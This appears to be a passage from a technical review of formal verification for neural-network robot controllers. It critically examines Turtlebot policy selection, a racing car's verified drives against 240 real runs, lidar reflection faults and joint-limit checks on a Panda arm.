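Each training run produced a family of five policies, so Amir and colleagues could also check whether longer training preserves good behaviour. They call a family unstable if one policy satisfies a cycle property and a later policy from the same run violates it. For each algorithm, they checked 52 families against two cycle properties, and they found 21 cases of instability for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and 1 for PPO.

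They point out that this fits the design of PPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO also has fewer cycle violations overall, so it has fewer chances to lose the property. The difference in violations can't be the whole explanation, because Reinforce has slightly more known violations than DDQN (125 against 112) but about half as many losses. The loss count for DDQN is probably too low, since Marabou left more than half of DDQN's cycle queries unanswered, and an unanswered query can hide a loss but can't add one.

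In a later paper, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the same group (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) trained thousands of policies on a grid game and on mapless navigation, and mapped the parts of the input space where each policy breaks a property. They found that these unsafe regions move during training in ways that are hard to predict. A proof about a policy therefore does not apply to the same policy after further training, even if its success rate barely changes, and the designer has to verify the exact network that will run on the robot.

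### How strong was the competing attack?

Amir and colleagues also tested whether a method that needs much less compute could have done the same filtering. They ran the Basic Iterative Method, a gradient attack that changes every input a little at each step, on all the collision queries with the same slack margin as the verifier.

| Algorithm | Violations found by the attack | Violations found by Marabou | Share found by the attack |
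|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 | 88% |
| PPO | 345 | 600 | 58% |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 | 67% |

The attack was fairly weak. It started once per query, from the centre of the input region, and took 40 steps of 0.01. In the standard form of the method, each step moves each input by exactly the step size, so no input could move more than 0.4 from its starting value. The free beams start at 0.6 and range from 0.2 to 1, so the attack could reach the ends of their range only if every step went the same way. The target's direction starts at 0.5 and ranges from 0 to 1, so the attack could not reach values below 0.1 or above 0.9, which make up a fifth of all target directions.

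More steps and several random starting points would have removed this limit with little extra computing. So would plain random sampling, which Amir and colleagues did not try on the Turtlebot. Running a 32-unit network 10,000 times takes very little computing. That many random samples will almost certainly find a violation that fills a thousandth of the input region, but have only about a 1 percent chance of finding one that fills a millionth. The 33 percent miss rate therefore comes from one weak attack and probably overstates the verifier's advantage over a competent search.

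Counting violations also overstates the effect on selection, because the filter rejects a policy after one violation and most policies had two or three. The 1,421 violations found by the attack must belong to at least 474 policies and could belong to all 752. Amir and colleagues do not report how many policies the attack would have rejected.

Later comparisons used better attacks, but on other networks. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) computed the largest gap between the outputs of two networks anywhere in an input region, first with a verifier and then with attacks. On 120 pairs of networks for Aurora, a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet, a single-step attack matched the verifier on 70 pairs. An iterative attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) matched it on 104. Amir and colleagues used the gaps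 to discard poor networks under three rules. With PGD's values, two of the rules still removed every poor network, but the third kept a poor one.

The attacks did worse on two classic control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley, where the search had to satisfy extra conditions on the outputs. A purpose-built attack matched the verifier on 56 and 38 of 120 pairs, respectively, and poor networks survived under every rule. An extended version of the study, *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), adds random sampling, which also let poor networks through on some tasks. But it used only 1,000 samples per task, which is few for a network with 30 inputs like Aurora's.

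Work on image classifiers suggests that even a strong attack misses some violations. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a handwritten "eight" that PGD failed to attack after 200 steps and ten random restarts, although an exact solver found a change within the same size limit that made the network misclassify it as a "two". *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that PGD missed more often as the permitted change grew, and that the misses were concentrated on images where only a change close to the limit would work. The Turtlebot regions are very wide, so a better attack would presumably still have missed some of the violations that Marabou found.

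Amir and colleagues also describe gradient attacks as unsuited to loops, which involve several decisions. This seems too strong. The sliding window leaves only 14 free numbers in a 12-step cycle, so a program could sample those numbers, run the network 12 times and check for a full circle. Such a search might have found answers to some of the 450 queries on which Marabou ran out of time.

### Could a real room produce the violating scan?

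Amir and colleagues assume that a robot without a map can get any possible sensor reading. Their queries therefore let the readings vary independently, so a counterexample may correspond to surroundings not found in any ordinary room.

The assumption that any combination of distances can occur is reasonable for this robot because it uses so few beams. Seven thin posts, one on each beam, can produce any combination of seven distances. Posts on neighbouring beams 20 cm from the sensor would stand about 10 cm apart. The simplest collision scan, with one near reading and six clear ones, needs only a single post, such as a chair leg. With beams 1° apart, posts at that distance would have to stand 3.5 mm apart, and most arbitrary scans would be physically unrealistic.

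Two weaker objections remain. First, rooms mostly consist of walls and furniture, so some scans are far more common than others, and a SAT result doesn't show how common its counterexample is. Second, a query about one decision ignores how the robot got into that position, so a policy might fail on a scan that its own earlier choices always prevent. For example, the less cautious surviving policy does not drive straight at an obstacle closer than 0.42 metres, so it would normally see one at 0.185 metres only if it turned to face something beside it or somebody put the obstacle there.

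The 2024 follow-up by Corsi and colleagues found that violating inputs can cluster in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to visit, and that even a few of them can have a large effect on safety. They also proposed a collision rate for these inputs, calculated by empirically evaluating violating points that the verification procedure has listed. This is more useful than a bare SAT answer for a designer who wants to know which violations lead to crashes.

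### What ran on the physical robot

Amir and colleagues write that extensive experiments on an actual Turtlebot confirmed that the policies their method flagged were flawed. As evidence, they provide a short video and state that they used the robot to validate collisions and loops the verifier had found. They do not say how many runs they did, how many policies they tried, or how they arranged the obstacles for each run. They report no physical trial of the two surviving policies.

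These trials are still useful because running a counterexample on the robot tests what a computer can't check, such as whether a real obstacle produces similar readings and whether the step ends in a collision. Confirmed cases show that at least some of the violations correspond to real behaviour.

The study shows that the verifier finds real faults, but not how much safer the two surviving policies are in practice. Measuring that would require running surviving and rejected policies on the same courses and comparing their failure counts. Because the rejected policies rarely failed in training, the comparison might need hundreds of runs to reveal a difference.

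### Is the filter worth using?

Testing could not easily have separated these policies. If all 780 truly succeeded on 98 percent of journeys, each would have a 13 percent chance of completing 100 test journeys without a failure. About 100 of them would then have perfect scores, and choosing among the top scorers would mostly reward luck. The verifier found large differences, with no collision-free policies from DDQN and 24 from PPO, although both had passed the same success threshold.

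The difficulty is that the collision queries gave almost the same answer for everyone. About 91 percent of them came back SAT. Marzari and colleagues describe the usual precondition in such checks as a small neighbourhood around one state, chosen to allow for sensor noise. The Turtlebot preconditions are much broader than this, and a network with one tiny faulty corner gets the same verdict as one that drives into most obstacles. The near-total failure may say more about the size of the region than about how the robots behave. (A violation rate, the share of the region on which the policy fails, would separate the two cases.)

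I think this objection has limited force, because the 28 policies that passed show that a network of this size can satisfy the properties without being trained to. Amir and colleagues write that PPO's policies are more robust in corner cases but do not necessarily perform better.

A more practical objection is that a few lines of code could enforce all three collision properties on any of the 780 policies. The robot already measures the relevant distances, so a rule could discard the forward score whenever one of the three central beams reads 0.185 or less. Amir and colleagues reply that such guards are good at blocking an action but sometimes less suited to specifying what the robot should do instead, whereas selection leaves the policy's decisions intact. They are partly right, because a guarded robot could turn away from an obstacle, turn back towards the target at the next step and repeat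 this forever. A designer who used the guard would therefore need to run the loop queries on the policy and guard together. For collisions alone, though, the guard seems simpler than training hundreds of policies and hoping that one passes.

### Selecting policies after 2022

The closest successor, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023), used the same kind of filter on a simulated medical robot. The policies were trained to steer a small capsule with a camera through a model of the colon. Each policy received the camera image as a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values and chose among five movements. A bright row or column along an edge of the grid means the wall is near on that side, so each of four properties forbids moving towards a bright edge.

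They mainly changed how they built the pool. They compared ordinary PPO with a constrained version that also penalizes each step in contact with the wall. During training, the constrained version adjusts the penalty's multiplier λ, raising it when total contact exceeds a set limit. They verified 300 policies of each kind.

| Forbidden movement | Policies violating it, PPO | Policies violating it, constrained PPO |
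|---|---|---|
| Up | 300 | 221 |
| Down | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that pass all four** | **0** | **3** |

Both methods reached the end of the colon in every simulated test. The constraint reduced the number of violations of every property, and the only three policies that passed were trained with it, but 99 percent of the policies trained with it still had a violation. Penalizing average contact does not remove rare mistakes, so the designer still needs a separate check after training.

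Unlike the Turtlebot study, this one reports the performance of a policy that passed the filter and plots where one of the PPO policies violated the properties during a simulated run. The policy that passed travelled a shorter distance than ordinary PPO in three of the four colon models, so passing the filter did not make it inefficient. The plotted violations, mostly at sharp bends, show that violating inputs did occur in operation, at least in simulation. The study did not include a physical robot.

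Other methods don't require specifying a forbidden action. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) uses verification to choose the members of an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. The 2023 study of generalization that also compared attacks selects policies by how closely they agree, on the theory that good policies resemble each other while bad ones fail in different ways.

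The method needs only a region of inputs and a way to measure the distance between two outputs. For each pair of networks, the verifier finds α, the largest distance between their outputs anywhere in the region. A network's disagreement score is its average α against all the others. Suppose networks A and B differ by at most 2, A and C by at most 9, and B and C by at most 10. The scores are 5.5 for A, 6 for B and 9.5 for C, so the program removes C first. It then recalculates the scores and repeats the process, removing the highest-scoring quarter of the networks each time, until the remaining scores are similar.

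Amir and colleagues trained 16 pole-balancing policies on a short platform. Only five still performed well on a platform about four times as long. The method kept three policies, all from those five. For Aurora, nine of 16 policies performed poorly on network conditions outside their training, and the method removed all nine.

The method depends on the pool containing enough good policies. In the car task, it raised the chance of picking a good policy from 71 percent to at least 99 percent when the pool had ten good policies and four bad ones. With only two good policies and four bad ones, the chance rose from 33 percent to between 54 and 63 percent, depending on the rule for discarding policies. This matters for a pool like the Turtlebot's, where almost every policy has a fault. If most of the policies share the same mistake, they will agree with each other, and the method will keep them.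 The verifier proves that the remaining policies behave alike, but it is an empirical assumption that they also behave well.

Marzari's doctoral thesis of February 2026, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, keeps explicit safety properties but tries to avoid writing them by hand, which he considers brittle. Instead, he collects them automatically by drawing small regions around unsafe states and merging similar ones. He also verifies the policy during training instead of at the end, so that the results guide what it learns. Properties made this way should suffer less from the breadth problem, because each one starts from a specific unsafe state instead of a wide box of possible scans. However, they would not cover a danger that never came up during collection.

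## A racing car: a proof over a whole drive, followed by 240 real runs

The selection methods above check one decision at a time, or a few linked ones. A proof about a whole drive also needs equations for how the robot moves and what its sensors will read from each new position. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, attempted such proofs for twelve policies that steer a small racing car through a hallway, and completed ten. They then drove the real car 240 times. The study is probably the most direct test so far of whether a verified policy behaves well on hardware.

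### The car and its hallway as equations

The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale platform for an autonomous racing competition. It can reach about 40 miles per hour, but Ivanov and colleagues held the throttle constant, which gives a speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The policy controls only the steering angle δ, which it sets ten times per second, up to 15° either side of straight ahead.

They describe the car's motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel and leaves out tyre forces. The state consists of the position (*x*, *y*), the speed *v* and the heading θ, which change at these rates:

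- *x* changes at the rate *v* · cos θ
- *y* changes at the rate *v* · sin θ
- *v* changes at the rate −1.633 · *v* + 1.633 · 0.2 · (*u* − 4), where *u* = 16 is the throttle
- θ changes at the rate *v* · tan δ / 0.45, where 0.45 m is the distance between the axles

The speed settles where its rate of change is zero, at 0.2 · (16 − 4) = 2.4 metres per second. At this speed and full steering lock, the heading changes by 2.4 · tan 15° / 0.45 = 1.43 radians per second, or about 82° per second. A 90° turn therefore takes at least 1.1 seconds, or eleven decisions, and the car's tightest circle has a radius of 1.68 metres.

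*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same car, reports that the hallway is 1.5 m wide. This leaves little room at the corners: a full-lock turn that starts and ends on the centre lines of the two hallways passes about 0.36 m from the inside corner, and the property that Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove requires a clearance of 0.3 m.

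They also set the car's slip angle to zero. The slip angle is the small difference between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, and its formula contains an arctangent that most tools for such proofs can't handle. They saw no significant loss of accuracy at these speeds.

The lidar model predicts each beam's reading from the car's position and heading. Near a turn, a beam can hit any of four walls. The model compares the beam's direction with the directions of the two corners to find which wall it hits, and then calculates the reading as *d* / cos φ, where *d* is the perpendicular distance to that wall and φ is the angle between the beam and the perpendicular. If the beam hits nothing within 5 m, the reading is 5 m.

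The division by cos φ makes some beams very sensitive to the car's heading. If a side wall is 0.75 m away, rotating the car by 1° changes the reading of a beam perpendicular to the wall by about a tenth of a millimetre. The same rotation can increase the reading of a beam 80° from the perpendicular from 4.32 m to 4.79 m. A small uncertainty about the heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in the policy's input.

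Unlike in the Turtlebot queries, the robot's position determines the readings here, so the proof covers only scans that this hallway could produce. However, it applies only to an empty hallway with these dimensions.

### Twelve policies

A full scan has 1,081 beams, 0.25° apart. Most of the policies take only 21 of them, 11.5° apart, and have two layers of 64 or 128 units. The units use tanh, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. The output is a steering angle between −15° and 15°, so there is no list of actions to rank and no slack margin to choose.

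Ivanov and colleagues trained the policies in simulation with two algorithms. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains one network to estimate future reward and another to choose actions that raise the estimate. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) uses two estimating networks to make training more stable. They ran each algorithm three times for each of the two network sizes, which gave twelve policies.

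The reward was 10 − 0.05 · δ² per step, where δ is the steering angle, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. The steering penalty did not apply in turns, where it had led training into a poor solution. If δ is in degrees, the penalty for full lock on a straight is 11.25, more than the 10 points earned per step. Ivanov and colleagues penalized large steering angles partly because smooth policies are easier to verify, so this is another case of designing for verification.

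### The property: seven seconds and one turn

The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds. The property requires that it never comes within 0.3 m of a wall. Since the bicycle model treats the car as a point, part of the 0.3 m has to cover the car's width.

The controller makes 70 decisions in seven seconds. If the car starts from rest, it covers about 15 m in that time, enough to reach top speed, take one right turn and get roughly to the middle of the next hallway. The proof does not cover the second turn, because the car may enter the next hallway at a position or heading outside the original starting range. Ivanov and colleagues suggest dividing long drives into segments as future work.

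### Turning a network into differential equations

They used Verisig, a tool from an earlier paper by Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018). Engineers already had programs that compute reachable sets for hybrid systems, which follow differential equations within each of several modes and jump between modes when a condition is met. The car is a hybrid system because a beam's formula changes when the beam sweeps past a corner. Verisig rewrites the neural network as a hybrid system too, so that one program can analyze the car and the network together.

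The rewriting works because tanh solves a simple differential equation. If *z* is the weighted sum that enters a unit and *t* is an artificial clock, separate from driving time, then the function *g*(*t*) = tanh(*t* · *z*) starts at 0 and changes at the rate *z* · (1 − *g*²). At *t* = 1, *g* equals tanh(*z*), the unit's output. For *z* = 0.5, *g* climbs at an initial rate of 0.5 and reaches 0.462 at *t* = 1.

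Each layer of the network becomes one mode in which all its units follow these equations for one unit of clock time. The system then jumps to the next layer's mode, computing that layer's weighted sums from the values it has reached and resetting the clock. After the last layer, it jumps to the car's equations, which run for 0.1 seconds of driving with the new steering angle. The car's new position determines the next scan, and the cycle repeats 70 times.

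This translation is exact. The approximation comes from Flow\*, the program that computes the reachable sets. Flow\* represents each quantity by a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. For a unit whose weighted sum *z* lies between 0.5 and 0.6, one possible Taylor model is 0.4621 + 0.7864 · (*z* − 0.5), with an error between −0.0038 and 0.

Plain intervals would record only that the output lies between 0.462 and 0.537. The polynomial also records how the output depends on *z*, and through *z* on where the car started. This avoids much of the loss of dependencies that spoiled the interval calculation in the two-input example. Errors still accumulate, because each of the 70 decisions starts from the previous decision's approximate set.

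### Why an unfinished proof is not a violation

Verisig with Flow\* is sound but not complete. If part of the computed set comes within 0.3 m of a wall, the modelled car may violate the property or the set may just be too large. The tool doesn't distinguish these cases, and it returns no counterexample.

No tool could remove this limitation in general, because reachability for nonlinear hybrid systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every such question. Reachability is difficult even for the network alone when its units are smooth. Ivanov and colleagues showed in 2018 that it is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the weights. For deeper networks, their proof assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory.

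The user can shrink the excess by cutting the starting range into slices and proving each one separately. Ivanov and colleagues first cut the car's range into 40 slices of 0.5 cm. If these failed, they tried slices of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. They listed a policy as unfinished if it was still undecided after ten hours on 0.1 cm slices.

An unfinished proof sometimes indicates a real fault. In the 2018 paper, Verisig proved that a policy for a simulated car in a valley would reach the top with a reward of at least 90 from all starting positions except a narrow strip at one end. Ivanov and colleagues had to search that strip themselves to find a starting point from which the car earned only 88.

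A 2019 preprint of the study (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, *Case Study*) lists two DDPG racing-car policies with 128 units per layer as unfinished, and reports that the tool crashed on a TD3 policy of the same size. The 2020 paper lists all three as verified. "Unverified" here therefore means that the computation did not finish, and a policy's status can change if somebody improves the tool or runs it for longer.

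### How far the proofs scaled

The largest input for which Verisig produced nearly complete results had 41 beams, just under 4 percent of a full scan, and the policy had 64 units per layer. Runs with 41 beams and 128 units, and with 61 beams and either 64 or 128 units, did not finish. In the 41-beam, 64-unit run, two of the 100 slices were still running after 24 hours, when Ivanov and colleagues stopped them, so the proof covers 98 percent of the starting range.

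Beams add a lot of computation because of the corners. If the car's position is uncertain, a beam that points close to a corner could hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow each possibility separately. The policies with 21 beams averaged between 1.3 and 3.0 such paths per slice. Ivanov and colleagues write that the complexity grows exponentially with the number of beams.

With 21 beams, computing a single slice took 1.1 to 6.4 hours. Across all slices, this comes to about 50 to 470 hours of processor time per policy, although the slices can run in parallel.

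Ivanov and colleagues report that analyzing the network takes roughly 10 percent of the verification time. Their figures give 8 to 12 percent for the 64-unit policies with 21 lidar beams and 17 to 20 percent for the 128-unit ones. Eliminating the network analysis would therefore cut the total time by at most a fifth. Most of the time goes into analyzing the car and, above all, the lidar. Faster network verifiers, such as those that compete in VNN-COMP, do not speed up that part.

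### 240 runs in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues ran the physical tests in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the model. They first parked the car in a known position and compared its scans with the model's predictions. More than 90 percent of the beams that had not reflected off a shiny surface were within 5 cm of the prediction. The lidar equations contain no error term, so the theorem does not cover even a 5 cm error, though a policy that steers smoothly should tolerate it.

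They then ran each policy for seven seconds at a time, ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unchanged. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. This requirement is weaker than the proved property, which a car would violate by passing 10 cm from a wall.

| Policy | Proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
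|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | 0.2 cm slices | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 2 | 0.5 cm slices | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | unfinished | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 1 | 0.2 cm slices | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | 0.2 cm slices | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | unfinished | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | 0.5 cm slices | 8/10 | 9/10 |
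| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | 0.5 cm slices | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 3 | 0.5 cm slices | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | 0.5 cm slices | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | 0.5 cm slices | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 3 | 0.5 cm slices | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| **Total** | | **109/120** | **72/120** |

The first policy in the table has a complete proof that it stays 0.3 m from the walls, but it crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. Although the theorem is still true of the model, the real hallway violated one of its assumptions.

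One of these counts is uncertain. For the second TD3 policy with 128 units, the 2020 paper gives five safe runs in the unmodified hallway, but the 2019 preprint gives nine, the figure Waite and colleagues use. If nine is correct, the total rises from 72 to 76, which would not change any of the comparisons below.

### Did the proofs predict which policies crashed?

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the runs in the covered hallway that the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance". If so, the policies without a finished proof should do worse.

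| Group | Surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified policies | 90/100 | 64/100 |
| Two unverified policies | 19/20 | 8/20 |
| Four verified DDPG policies | 35/40 | 14/40 |
| Six verified TD3 policies | 55/60 | 50/60 |

With the surfaces covered, the unverified policies were safe in 95 percent of runs and the verified ones in 90 percent. The difference means little, because 19 safe runs out of 20 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 75 to nearly 100 percent. But the results show no sign of the correlation that the claim describes.

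In the unmodified hallway, safety differed much more by training algorithm than by whether a policy was verified. TD3 policies were safe in 50 of 60 runs, and DDPG policies in 22 of 60. Verified policies were safe in 64 percent of runs and unverified ones in 40 percent, but all six TD3 policies were verified and both unverified policies were trained with DDPG. Among the DDPG policies alone, the verified ones were safe in 35 percent of runs and the unverified ones in 40 percent.

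The slice width needed to verify a policy might be more informative than the verdict. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a policy that needs narrower slices is less robust to small changes in its input. Consistent with this, the seven policies verified with 0.5 cm slices were safe in 52 of 70 runs in the unmodified hallway, while the three that needed 0.2 cm slices were safe in 12 of 30. But six of the seven are TD3 policies, and the seventh, a DDPG policy, was safe in only 2 of 10 runs, so the pattern does not hold within DDPG.

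The data do support a more modest claim, that where the lidar behaved roughly as in the model, policies that were safe in the model were usually safe on the real car. This finding is about the simulator's accuracy, and it holds for the unverified policies too. All twelve policies were trained in the same simulator, and none had a known violation there. To measure what the proof adds, Ivanov and colleagues would have needed to test some policies that crash in the model from certain starting points, and to start the real car from those points.

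Verified policies crashed ten times in the covered hallway, which would not have happened if the theorem's assumptions had held during those runs.

### Beams that disappear

A lidar measures distance from light that returns to the sensor. If a beam hits a shiny surface and reflects away, the sensor detects no obstacle in that direction. In the model, a wall 0.5 m away then reads as 5 m away. A policy that has learned to steer towards open space could plausibly respond as if this were the entrance to the next hallway.

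Ivanov and colleagues could not cover every such surface, and they attribute the remaining crashes in the covered hallway to the same fault. In the unmodified hallway, several beams failed at once. They reproduced this in simulation by deleting five beams at random around the turn and rerunning four of the verified policies.

| Policy | Safe in simulation, five beams missing | Safe in real unmodified hallway |
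|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | 24% | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | 51% | 4/10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | 75% | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | 83% | 9/10 |

The four policies rank in the same order in both columns. This is weak evidence with so few policies, but a simple simulated fault seems to have been more informative about the real hallway than the proofs were.

Ivanov and colleagues tried training with the fault in the simulator, but neither algorithm produced a policy that could handle it. They had already used random starting conditions and added measurement noise, the usual methods for narrowing the sim-to-real gap. These prepare a policy for small errors, but a missing beam can change a reading by several metres. They suggest convolutional networks, which are better suited to large scans, or recurrent networks, which could use earlier scans to predict what a beam should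 read. Both would have been harder to verify with the tools of 2020.

### Measuring the risk instead of proving safety

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, estimated risk from simulated drives instead of seeking absolute proof. They trained six new policies for the same turn and simulated 50,000 drives for each policy under each of three lidar models. The first gave ideal readings with a little noise. The second dropped five randomly chosen beams for the whole drive. The third was a generative network trained on the real scans from 2020 to imitate the lidar faults in that hallway.

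For each drive, they recorded how far the car stayed outside the forbidden distance from the wall, or how far it went inside. They then estimated the level that the worst tenth of drives exceeded. A positive value means that more than about one drive in ten broke the limit, and a negative value means that no more than about one in ten did.

All six policies had negative risk values with the ideal lidar and positive values with both faulty ones, and their ranking changed. The policy with the lowest risk on ideal readings (−0.091) had the highest risk under the learned lidar model (0.122). The best policy under the learned model (0.055) was second worst on ideal readings. Cleaveland and colleagues found little correlation between performance on ideal and faulty readings, which fits the real runs of 2020. A designer who picked the policy with the widest safety margin in the ideal model could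 have ended up with the worst one for the actual hallway.

They also checked how realistic the lidar models were by comparing the steering commands each produced on the straight with those from real scans. The learned model came closest for all six policies. The model that deleted five random beams was no closer than the ideal model for three policies, and only slightly closer for the other three. Real reflections depend on where the shiny surfaces are, and they come and go as the car moves.

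### Proofs that allow for missing beams

Waite and colleagues returned to formal proof in 2023, with an approach that does cover missing beams. They estimated the car's position at each moment in 115 of the drives recorded in 2020, then trained a classifier that uses the car's position, its heading and the ideal scan to predict which beams will reflect. The model sets those beams to the maximum range.

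After robust training failed, they instead trained a small denoiser, a network with one layer of 100 units that converts a faulty scan back to the ideal one. The original policy is unchanged and receives the corrected scan.

Verisig then had to analyze the classifier, denoiser and policy networks for every decision. Waite and colleagues verified one of the TD3 policies with 64 units (no. 2 in the table above) for the same 20 cm starting range and 70 decisions. The proof needed 8,236 slices, most of them 0.025 mm wide, and each slice took about three hours on average. If each slice used one processor core, the total was 2.8 years of processor time, compared with about 90 hours for the same policy in 2020.

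This is the strongest formal result on the benchmark, but it depends on the accuracy of the learned fault model. The classifier used in the proof predicted the complete pattern of missing beams correctly for 87 percent of the scans it was trained on. There were too few drives to set some aside for testing. On average, the modelled scans led to steering close to that from real scans, but the largest errors equalled the full 30° steering range.

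They also compared crash rates. Without the denoiser, the policy they verified was safe in 92 percent of simulated drives and in 9 of 10 real ones. For one of the DDPG policies, however, the simulation gave 88 percent and the real hallway 4 in 10. (Their description of all twelve original policies as verified also conflicts with the 2020 paper, which lists two as unfinished.)

The proof covers the reflections that the classifier predicts for each position, plus the alternatives where its output is uncertain. It does not cover every possible set of missing beams. There are 20,349 ways to lose five beams out of 21, and the set can change from one scan to the next. Waite and colleagues did not drive the physical car with the denoiser, and they list that as future work.

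A run-time monitor can also look for bad scans during the drive. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, a 2025 paper, tests such a monitor on one of the 64-unit DDPG policies from 2020. The simulated faults include three missing beams, five missing beams and heavy random noise.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), the most recent work in this line, replaces the learned fault model with a statistical bound. A network estimates the car's state from the lidar, and conformal prediction uses the network's errors on recorded drives to bound its errors on new ones. With 99 recorded drives and one error score for each, a new drive from the same distribution has at least a 95 percent probability of scoring no higher than the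 95th smallest score.

Bounding each step separately is the simplest way to apply this over time, but it requires a lot of data. For 95 percent confidence over all 70 steps, each step would need a confidence of 1 − 0.05/70, which takes at least 1,399 recorded drives. Geng and colleagues instead use the fact that errors depend on where the car is, since beams reflect at particular places and angles. They divide the car's possible states into regions, bound the error in each, and use these bounds in a reachability analysis. On a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time.

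The guarantee is a probability over random starts and random errors, so some points in the starting range may still be unsafe. Only the network that estimates the car's state was learned. The steering came from a PID controller, a standard feedback formula, so the result does not extend to policies that steer directly from the scan, as all twelve did in 2020.

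## Robot arms: reaching, pulling tissue and grasping

The racing-car proofs needed equations for the whole drive because the hallway determined which steering commands were dangerous. Some of a robot arm's dangers are easier to specify. Each joint has a limit it must not turn past, and the arm measures its own joint angles, so a designer can name the forbidden action at each limit without modelling the room. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021) checked such properties for the Panda, a commercial robot arm. They also checked Turtlebot policies and networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Their program, ProVe (short for Property Verifier), measures the violation rate, which is the share of a property's input region on which the policy breaks the property.

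### The Panda's joint limits

The policy turns the arm's joints a little at a time until the arm reaches a target point. Its nine inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, are the angles of six joints and the three coordinates of the target. It has twelve outputs, two per joint, which are the scores for turning that joint by 2° in each direction. The arm makes the highest-scoring turn, so only one joint moves at each step.

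Corsi and colleagues trained the policies with Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to the deep Q-network. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020), an earlier study of the same task, used two layers of 64 ReLU units. With nine inputs and twelve outputs, such a network has 5,580 trainable parameters. It has 128 ReLU units, four times as many ReLU units as Amir and colleagues' Turtlebot policy.

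Every joint has a left limit and a right limit, which gives twelve properties. The one for the first joint's left limit has this form:

- *x*₀ = 1, so the first joint is at its left limit
- *x*₁ to *x*₈ each lie between 0 and 1, so the other joints and the target can be anywhere
- the score for turning the first joint left must be lower than at least one of the other eleven scores

Corsi and colleagues describe the joint as "close to" its limit in their text, but their formula covers only a joint exactly at the limit. A joint 1° short of its limit therefore falls outside the precondition, even though the arm moves in steps of 2° and one more step would carry the joint 1° too far. The property is adequate if the joint only stops a whole number of steps from the limit. Otherwise, the precondition should cover the last 2° of the joint's range.

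The properties don't cover collisions with the table, people or the arm itself, and they don't require the arm to reach its target. A simple rule could enforce them, as it could the Turtlebot's collision properties. The analysis is therefore more useful for measuring what the policy has learned than for protecting the arm.

### From intervals to a violation rate

Interval arithmetic is poorly suited to comparing scores. Suppose that over inputs *d* from 0 to 1, one action scores *d* and another scores *d* + 0.1. The second action always scores higher, but the intervals for the two scores, [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1], overlap, so they don't show which is higher. Splitting the input range into 16 equal pieces solves this. On the first piece, the intervals are [0, 0.0625] and [0.1, 0.1625], which don't overlap, and the same is true on the other 15.

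ProVe applies this idea to a whole network in four steps:

1. It cuts the property's input region into boxes.
2. It bounds every score over each box with interval arithmetic.
3. It compares the bounds. If the forbidden action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound, the property holds throughout the box. If the forbidden action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, the policy breaks the property throughout the box. Otherwise the box stays undecided.
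4. It halves the undecided boxes along one input and repeats the process.

At the end, ProVe adds up the volumes of the violating boxes and divides by the volume of the original region. It also returns the boxes themselves as counterexamples. (Corsi and colleagues use "SAT" for a property that holds, the reverse of Marabou's usage.)

The order in which the program halves the sides of a box affects how many boxes it has to store. In his thesis, Corsi compares three rules on a version of the pole-balancing task with two inputs. After 21 rounds, halving the longest side of each box needed over 90 percent less memory than the worst case.

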